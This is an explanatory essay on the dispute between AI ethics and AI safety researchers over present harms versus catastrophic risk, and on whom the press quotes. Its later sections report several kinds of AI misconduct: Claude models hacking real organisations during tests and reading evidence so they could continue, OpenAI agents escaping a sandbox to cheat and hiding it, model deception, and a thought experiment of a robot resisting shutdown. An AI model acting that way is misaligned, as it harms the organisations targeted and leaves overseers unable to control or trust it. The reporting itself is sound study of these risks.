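# Present harms or future catastrophe: the public dispute over AI risk and whom the press quotes

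## Two groups of researchers and how their dispute became public

Two research communities study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. AI ethics researchers study the social effects of systems already in use, including whether they treat people fairly, who answers for their mistakes, and whether anyone outside the company can find out how they reach a decision. AI safety researchers work on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliable, under control and in line with what people intend. Members of both communities think that companies are building AI with too little care. They disagree about which dangers the public and governments should attend to first, and since 2023 they have carried on much of that dispute in open letters, television interviews and newspapers. Journalists' choices about whom to quote therefore affect which dangers the public hears about.

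### Where the two fields come from

Safety research began largely with philosophical writing about machines more intelligent than people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom, who argued that the possible outcomes are so extreme that research on control has to come first, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects any such machine built with current methods to escape control and kill everyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic, turned the worry into an engineering agenda of five problems. One is "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Another is how people can supervise a system whose work is too extensive for them to check. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try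 to work out where money and careers do the most good, has also heavily influenced the field. Many of its members rank preventing human extinction among the most important causes.

Ethics research draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its best-known findings come from testing products. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial-analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8% of the time. Researchers in the two fields can interpret the same failure differently. Amazon once built a recruiting tool that learned to prefer male candidates because most of the résumés in its training data came from men. A safety researcher would tend to say that the engineers gave the tool the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would trace the problem back to the hiring history recorded in the data, and would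 say that correcting the objective alone can't settle whose interests the tool should serve.

Both fields have ties to the technology industry. Many leading ethics researchers worked at large companies in 2020 "because that is where the money is", according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020). The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that this had done good in many ways but had created incentives that were perhaps not the best for science. In a later interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru complained that researchers had few funders to choose from besides corporations and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Safety researchers work at universities, nonprofits and the companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of the nonprofits rely on fortunes made in technology.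 Fortune (2023) reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, and that the Musk Foundation is a major donor to it.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics communities are. They collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword and mapped who had written with whom. Only 609 papers contained vocabulary from both fields, and 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. The split is less clean than that percentage suggests, because about half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields somewhere in their work.

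### Present, catastrophic, existential

A present harm is damage that AI systems are already doing to identifiable people or institutions. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking after facial-recognition software produced a false match. She was eight months pregnant, and police held her for 11 hours, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023).

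Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or disruption on a very large scale, whether or not humanity recovers. For example, somebody with little training might follow a language model's instructions for making a pathogen deadlier than any in nature, and then release it. Existential risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This is a narrower category, and a pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not fall into it. The usual example is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, that pursues its own goals and that nobody can switch off.

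Speakers on both sides blur the last two terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes these dangers seriously, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere and thinks the subject gets too much attention, did much the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Buolamwini, in her book *Unmasking AI*, moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without marking the boundaries between them. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a side in the dispute, but the examples come from both sides. Swoboda and colleagues would reserve "existential" for extinction alone, whereas philosophers such as Toby Ord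 also count permanent collapse or an inescapable dystopia. Because usage is so loose, two people can argue about whether "existential risk" deserves attention when one means a bioweapon and the other means human extinction.

### The Google paper, 2020 to 2021

The first public fight was over a paper about large language models, not over extinction. These models are the programs behind today's chatbots, and they learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it. In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru, Bender and several others had written the paper. In the draft, they warned that training the models uses a great deal of electricity, and that the training data are too large for anyone to check, so racist and sexist language gets in. They also warned that companies put research effort into bigger models when other approaches might achieve real understanding,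 and that the output is fluent enough to fool people, which makes it useful for misinformation.

Late that November, managers at Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it, requested a more open process, and wrote that she would consider resigning otherwise. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her. Google has always said that she resigned. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research and that Gebru had set conditions the company would not meet. Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against what they called research censorship.

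*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) came out in March 2021. It recommended that developers weigh environmental and financial costs first, document their datasets carefully and look for directions other than ever larger models. The "parrot" of the title is a program that strings likely words together without reference to their meaning. The paper carried four names, including the transparent alias "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In slides from a later talk, also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits seven people.

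### The pause letter and the reply, March 2023

Two years later, an open letter from the other community cited the same paper as its first reference. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check compliance. The letter also called for new regulators, liability for harm, watermarks on synthetic media and public money for safety research. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

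Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major were unhappy that the letter cited them. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters, and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." On 31 March the four published a joint reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They accused the institute of longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm for the sake of an imagined far future. They said the letter left out the exploitation of workers and mass data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for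 what their products put out, and that would give a say to the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants.

The charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is somewhat overstated. Its signatories asked about propaganda and lost jobs, and the four themselves endorsed its proposal for watermarks. But the letter doesn't mention the workers who filter training data or the artists whose work is in that data, and it focuses plainly on what more powerful systems might do next.

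### Hinton leaves Google, May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most current AI, became the public face of the dispute. On 1 May the *New York Times* published an interview in which he said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Fortune (2023) highlighted a near-term worry from the interview, that a flood of fake content would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true. A day later, he emphasized a different danger on CNN. Korn reported for the network that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on systems that were becoming smarter than people and might take control.

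In that interview, Jake Tapper asked Hinton whether he wished he had stood behind earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton answered that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines outsmarting people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee who had criticised the company, responded in Fast Company that the earliest and most concrete warnings had generally come from women, particularly Black women and women of color, and that it was notable whose concerns seemed easy to ignore. Hinton later told Rolling Stone that people needed to confront bias and discrimination "urgently", but he still considered a machine takeover the more serious threat. He said he had stayed silent about Gebru's departure because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it.

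The coverage of those weeks illustrates the terms researchers use to measure news. A frame is the storyline from which readers learn what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. The *Times* told the story of an inventor alarmed by his invention, under the headline "He Warns of Risks of AI He Helped Create". *Rolling Stone* told a story about companies that had dismissed people who knew better, under the headline "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI". A source is a person or organisation that a news story quotes or relies on for information. An industry source works for, owns or speaks for a commercial technology company, so Hinton stopped being one the day he left Google, even though he had worked there for ten years.

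A person has standing when journalists present them as a speaker with a view, and not only as a subject others discuss. In the Rolling Stone article, Gebru has standing but the Kenyan content moderators do not, at least in the passage about their work. It reports that some earn as little as $1.32 an hour and suffer trauma from the material they watch, but it quotes none of them. Researchers can count how many stories use a given frame and what share of the sources come from industry, and they can record which groups speak and which are only mentioned.

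### From one sentence to a summit, May to November 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but asked for nothing more specific. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people, including Hinton and Bengio, had signed by the day of release.

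The presence of the industry's own leaders was new. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did executives from Microsoft, but nobody from Meta's leadership did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Signatories from outside the industry included professors, a former president of Estonia and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. In the release, the center called it crucial to deal with harms that people were already suffering, but the widely circulated one-sentence statement did not mention them.

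*Nature* responded in June with an unsigned editorial that said to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in a reply by Price and Connelly (2023), *Nature and the Machines*. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which helps companies attract investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a small circle of executives and technologists control the discussion and excludes others. The editors asked for serious discussion of actual risks and for action to contain them. Their editorial gave a leading scientific journal's support to a view that had mostly come from ethics researchers and campaigners.

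The second complaint returned in the autumn, when the British government invited politicians and companies to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Other signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla. Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* that the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" and said it focused too much on remote existential risks from systems built by the same corporations that wanted to write the rules. They thought it neglected problems such as workers being fired by algorithm,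 loan applicants being profiled by postcode, and discredited predictive policing.

They demanded that a wider range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm be included on equal terms. They did not ask Sunak to drop future risks from the agenda, and wrote that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

The dispute continues in late 2026, although the two groups' concerns have moved closer together. The Future of Life Institute, which collected more than 134,000 signatures for a September 2025 statement against building superintelligence, warned in a March 2026 declaration about power concentrated in unaccountable institutions, much as the four had done in their reply to its first letter. Bender's *Media* lists press appearances as recent as July 2026, and when a researcher resigned that September, reporters again had to decide whom to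 call.

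## The case for putting present harms first

People who want present harms to come first generally argue from four premises. The first is that AI systems are already doing documented harm to identifiable people. The second is that engineers, courts and lawmakers understand the causes well enough to act. The third is that the people harmed have little say in the design or use of these systems. The fourth is that nobody can check predictions of future catastrophe, which are useful to the companies that make them. Anyone who accepts all four has a strong reason to deal with wrongful arrests before rogue superintelligence.

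The argument's best-known proponents don't agree on every premise. The least compromising version is *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who once worked on Google's ethical AI team and now directs research at DAIR. They want people to stop talking about doom altogether. They also distrust the term "AI", which they regard as a marketing label for unrelated kinds of automation, from bail decisions to film recommendations. Joy Buolamwini doesn't object to preventing deadly systems. In AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, she suggests that governments ban lethal autonomous weapons, but objects to ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones. Timnit Gebru objects largely on engineering grounds. She thinks the industry went wrong when it began building single models meant to do everything.

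The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have similar priorities for different reasons. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that if AI behaves like earlier technologies, entrenched discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power are "far more important" than the catastrophic risks. But they are not typical of those who put present harms first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they deny being AI sceptics and say they are moving away from writing about present-day effects.

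### The record of harm

The standard example is from Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. Software searching 49 million photographs had matched his driving licence to a still from a video of a theft. According to Bender and Hanna, the detectives acknowledged the mistake only when Williams held the still up beside his face. Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was visibly pregnant, although the person in the footage was not.

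Other cases in the book involve different software. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's translation program translated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and the Israeli authorities arrested him without asking anyone who read Arabic. Schoolchildren use apps that "undress" people in photographs to humiliate their classmates, nearly always girls. Bender and Hanna say that 99% of deepfakes depict women.

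Cases like these show that a harm happens, but not how often. The evidence on rates is thinner and older. One measurement concerns a program from Epic, a medical software company, meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They attribute the gap to one of the program's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, as doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In testing, the program was therefore partly relying on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made. That clue is missing at the bedside, where the warning has to come before the diagnosis.

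The other measurement is an audit in which Buolamwini and Gebru had commercial programs guess the sex of African and European parliamentarians from photographs, then compared error rates by sex and skin tone. The worst program misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Neither study measured how many people were harmed. Missing a sepsis case does no harm if the doctor spots it anyway, and guessing a face's sex is a different task from matching it to a suspect. Most known false matches in American policing have involved Black people, which fits the audit, but nobody has a full list.

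This gap in the data is the best objection to the first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, the usual catalogue of such cases, draws on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover. Bender and Hanna concede that when hype doesn't lead to a visible injury, the harm is largely "diffuse or undocumented". Some widely predicted near-term harms have also not occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the use of AI to manipulate elections.

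The usual reply, which is correct, is that even one wrongful arrest creates a duty to put things right. This shows that the harm exists and is serious, but not how large it is, and ranking present against future dangers requires some idea of size. Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments collect the missing numbers through compulsory reporting of failures and closer monitoring of how people use AI.

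### Causes and remedies

Most of the harms in *The AI Con* occurred because somebody oversold an automated system and other people relied on it. In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had made up, and a court fined him. The same year a Texas professor asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, believed it when it answered yes, and gave the whole class incomplete grades. The remedy is a familiar one, which is to test the tool for the job it will do and have someone check the output before acting on it.

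Gebru locates the fault earlier, in the design. In *Frugal AI*, an AI Now Institute interview from early 2026, she uses speech recognition as an example. Older programs misheard words, but Whisper, OpenAI's general model for transcription and translation, sometimes invents whole passages. Doctors have been using it for notes on patients. In one case it turned a remark about a necklace into a sentence about a man with a "terror knife" who had killed people. Some of the systems doctors use don't keep the recording, so nobody can check the transcript against it. Gebru argues that engineers can make a tool safe only when they know what should go in and what should come out, but a chatbot accepts anything and may produce anything.

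Gebru would replace the giant models with many small ones, each built for a stated task by people who know the setting. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, for example, collects Māori speech with the willing help of Māori speakers, and refused to license the data to an American company. Lesan does similar work for Ethiopian languages and Ghana NLP for Ghanaian ones. She proposes that such groups share data and offer customers a single point of access. DAIR calculates that buying a $400,000 computer cluster would replace nearly $2 million a year in rented cloud computing.

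Legal measures have sometimes worked too. Facebook deleted a billion faceprints around the time it paid $650 million to settle claims that it had gathered them without consent, and Buolamwini takes this as proof that scrutiny can reverse a deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the circuit breakers that regulators imposed on stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part.

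But people don't always use a remedy they know about. Detroit's detectives needed only to look at the photograph, in 2020 and again in 2023. Advocates reply that this is why they want more attention on the problem, and they have a point, since public pressure can get people to use an easy fix they have neglected. The argument is weaker for harms that few people foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots can feed in some users, surprised most observers. Gebru's remedy is also difficult because people like the general tools. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were already using generative AI, though mostly not very often. Asking them to accept that the whole approach will never be safe is a much bigger demand than asking a hospital to test its software.

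### Who gets a hearing

Buolamwini calls people whom AI systems have harmed the "excoded". In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), she names three more men whom police arrested because of AI errors, Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, and adds that other victims may never make the news. Meredith Whittaker, quoted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, says low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and others are in danger now. She argues that waiting for a threat that also endangers the most privileged person alive implies that the others don't matter until then.

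One can answer that extinction would also kill low-wage workers, so caring about it is not, on its face, a preference for the rich. But a narrower version of Whittaker's point still holds. Powerful people can be expected to defend themselves against a danger they share without being reminded, but nothing guarantees that they will protect content moderators or wrongly arrested men from harms the powerful don't face.

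The people harmed by these systems aren't all equally excluded, either. In August 2020 the British authorities used an algorithm to assign A-level grades to students who couldn't sit their exams, partly on the basis of how earlier pupils at the same school had done. Hundreds of students demonstrated outside Downing Street, and the government withdrew the grades. The students had numbers, a shared grievance and a chance to protest in the capital, while the man with the bulldozer had none of these. The people who make this argument in public are also mostly academics and former Google employees, and interviewing a professor on television doesn't let a content moderator speak.

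Attending a policy discussion may not help much if someone else sets the question. In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, convened one of a series of forums on AI, which included civil rights groups as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Bender and Hanna relate that he began by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", jargon for the probability that AI kills everyone. (He also asked for their "p(hope)".) The answers ranged from 0 to 90%.

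### Predictions that nobody can check

Bender and Hanna take that spread of answers as evidence that p(doom) looks like a measurement but rests on no data. Some people who give such estimates are nearly as doubtful about them. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, told Fortune (2026) that her estimate was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Hinton has given a figure of 10% to 20%.

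Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism more carefully. They say a sound probability requires either a record of similar events, such as insurers have for car accidents, or an exact model, as in poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They also distinguish two reasons for uncertainty. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, they were uncertain because of the limits of their measurements, and further observation settled the question. Further observation can't settle a 10% chance of nuclear war in the same way, because it can't reveal what governments will do. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if more research could show that it is actually zero, as with the asteroid, and they put AI systems turning on humanity in that class.

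In the textbook story of AI catastrophe, a machine told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this would happen, because no one would give a system such power before it had proved itself on small jobs, so a robot that robbed a shop when sent out for paperclips would never get the bigger job. One objection is that a cleverer machine might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can test for.

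One of the main complaints in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, is that Narayanan and Kapoor label a risk speculative and then give it lower priority. The asteroid example supports this complaint well. Astronomers who saw a 2% chance of impact kept watching rather than setting the risk aside as speculative. Not knowing a probability is no evidence that it is small. The same applies to Bender and Hanna, who have no better record of past cases to support their view that the danger is imaginary.

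Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this, because they too want money for research on AI risks, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. But they reject an ungrounded number as the reason for drastic policy. They argue that leaving powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help against a superintelligence, but would make the ordinary dangers worse by concentrating power. So the premise is defensible as a limit on what a government may do on the basis of a guess, but not as a reason to ignore the subject.

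### Criti-hype, and whether fear is marketing

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that advertises a company's product by accepting and spreading exaggerated claims about what it can do. He discussed the term on a Vice podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. If a firm boasts that its software can steer voters at will, a critic who warns that the software will end democracy is repeating the same claim as a warning, and neither has checked whether the software works.

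The idea applies to critics of every kind, including those who put present harms first. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complains that academics who deplore technology's harms study whatever is newest and neglect what is hurting people now. The complaint has some merit. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will reoffend or mistreat a child. Most used statistical methods that are decades old. A critic who took "present harm" literally might spend less time on chatbots and more on this kind of software.

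The claim that companies spread fear to sell their products is a separate one, because it concerns their motives. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports Bender's view that warnings of a threat to humanity are part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims about AI's power. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that a frightening product may be the best advertising.

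If that's right, we would expect companies to publish alarming material that no rule requires, and to warn most loudly when they need money or goodwill. They would keep selling the technology they warn about, and profit from the warnings. Most firms that sell AI would join in, while people with nothing to sell would have much less reason to.

Several of these predictions hold up. Companies volunteer "system cards", documents that describe a model's training and failures. Quanta found that OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an unsettling story about the model but left out the prompts and other help people had given it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and kept releasing stronger models. Four months earlier, Microsoft had announced plans to put $10 billion into OpenAI. As a test of sincerity, Buolamwini suggests that a company afraid its tools could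 end humanity might decline to release them. Bender and Hanna offer another test in a passage quoted by Eye magazine, saying that people worried about the future of humanity ought to be pushing for decarbonisation. Instead, Bender and Hanna see a rush to build models that use more and more energy.

The timing can also look convenient. In September 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown in AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, observes that they did so just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

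The other predictions don't fit the evidence well. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during that round of warnings. A few days' prices are weak evidence, but advertising isn't supposed to frighten investors. The warnings also don't come from the whole industry. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which also sells models, thinks the subject gets too much attention.

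Plenty of people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Bengio and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben signed in 2023. Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the technology companies, hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the panel as a descent into doomerism in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Hinton's case is more mixed. He made a lot of money from AI when he and two students sold their company to Google for $44 million, but he gave up his job there to speak freely.

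The system cards are ambiguous too. A company that publishes its model's failures may be showing off, but it is also providing some of the openness critics demand. The claim that warnings are marketing is a reason to be cautious about executives as witnesses and to look closely at what they omit. But it doesn't explain why the worry is so common outside the companies, and a warning can be both profitable and true. Lennard's position is stronger because it doesn't depend on motive. She argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing known harms, whatever the executives believe.

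### If the systems are not weak

Bender and Hanna also believe that the technology can do far less than its sellers say, and this belief has aged badly. They finished their book in late 2024, and a hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, complains that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020. Bender has not changed her view much. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she attributed AI's prominence to enormous investment rather than technical advances.

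Other sceptics of company claims have conceded more. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, noting that the "single prompt" behind the system ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the result as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck.

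Part of this case fails if AI systems are highly capable. Bender and Hanna's dismissal of catastrophe depends on the systems being weak, since a program that merely strings likely words together isn't going to take over anything. Their claim that the systems are oversold also depends on it, because a tool that works as advertised doesn't hurt people by falling short. Fabricated court cases and medical notes should become rarer as models improve.

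Many of the other harms would remain if the technology improved, and some would get worse. An undressing app does harm because it works. Better face recognition would prevent wrongful arrests like Robert Williams's, but it would also make people easier to track. Hanna's idea of a near-term dystopia, quoted on the website of The AI Con, is that employers believe a sales pitch, lay off their full-time staff and hire them back for less. This could happen even if the tool couldn't do their jobs, and staff would have even less bargaining power if it could. The pay of content moderators and the use of artists' work without consent don't depend on how capable the finished model is.

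Narayanan and Kapoor's guide predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, because firms, laws and habits take so long to change. Factories, for example, needed nearly 40 years to get much out of electric power. Their view does assume that people can keep control of advanced systems, a claim about the future that becomes harder to defend as AI gets stronger. In a May 2026 newsletter post, they granted that slow adoption offers no protection from misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its workflow. They also admit that if their view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

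## The case for acting now on catastrophic risk

People who want governments to act now on catastrophic risk think that AI systems able to improve themselves may be only a few years away. They argue that nobody can yet reliably make very capable systems do what people intend, and that losing control of such systems could be irreversible. They conclude that governments have to act to prevent the harm before anyone can observe it.

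The argument's best-known advocates disagree about how much priority catastrophic risk should take over other problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put catastrophe first. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its argument, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be ready to destroy data centres with airstrikes if their owners broke a limit on computing power. Geoffrey Hinton also ranks a machine takeover above present harms, although he calls discrimination urgent.

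Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Yoshua Bengio are closer to wanting equal weight for present harms and future catastrophe. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), they, Hinton and other researchers warned that AI could increase social injustice and that humans could lose control of it. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

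### How soon

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), AI agents had become reliable enough by September to negotiate with suppliers and answer their owners' email, though they still made errors. AI systems were also solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

Mathematical answers are easier to check than most, so these results don't show that a system could run a company or a war. AI research matters more to the argument, because if AI systems take over designing and training their successors, each generation might build the next faster than people could. Fortune (2026) and most researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could continue into that stage (Financial Express, *‘AI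 could kill all humans’*). In July he and more than 1,100 other employees of AI companies had signed a statement on the danger. Shivam notes in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that people still firmly control the research, but that companies increasingly rely on AI for parts of it.

Employees may overrate what their own companies are building, or gain from saying it is powerful, but researchers elsewhere also expect powerful AI sooner than they did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys from 2022 and 2023. Typical forecasts for AI that matches people at every task or job moved between 13 and 48 years closer in little more than a year, depending on the question. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează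 asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% thought self-improving AI already existed, another 21% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. The first step of the argument is only that such systems *may* come soon, which is hard to deny on this evidence.

### Whether anyone can control them

Russell describes the basic difficulty as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In his example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Yudkowsky and Soares add that engineers grow neural networks through training rather than design them part by part, so they can't inspect a system's plans. They also expect the goals people specify in training to stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself.

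In 2026 evidence came from real incidents rather than thought experiments. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into organisations' computers during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them online. Anthropic at first described the incidents as more like operational failures, but changed its mind after rerunning them from various points with altered evidence. In the worst case, clearer signs that the target was real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and would risk harm to finish a task. Its audits before release had not shown how serious the problem was.

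The incidents support the claim that developers can't reliably predict or restrain what their models do, but they don't show a model pursuing aims of its own. The testers had asked the models to hack and had left off the usual safeguards. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In simulated versions of the tests, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the worst model.

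In another case that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment to cheat on their tasks. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents hid their misbehaviour and that OpenAI effectively lost control of them.

In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This is probably the best evidence for the second step, because a safety margin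 that depends on limited ability will shrink as ability grows. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also calls the risk from today's models low but says the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

### A loss that nobody could reverse

Yudkowsky says a machine might kill people without hating them because "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also quotes Nick Bostrom, who adds that people depend on many local resources that a superintelligence might take. Hinton has talked about engineered viruses and cyberattacks, and thinks a system could cause chaos just by talking to people.

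Other researchers describe a slower route to catastrophe that doesn't involve an attack. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it". In this account, each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and people realize too late that they can't take the power back.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Krueger and Andrew Critch also gave reasons to doubt that people would deal with such a danger in time. Nature has not wiped humanity out in the past 10,000 years, so if extinction comes this century, human activity will almost certainly be the cause. Yet politicians seldom plan beyond their own time in office, and official risk assessments rarely count future generations. Bengio thinks AI may not give governments decades to respond, as climate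 change did.

The employees who signed the July statement concluded that no company can slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, so that society could "buy time" if it had to, but they did not ask for a pause.

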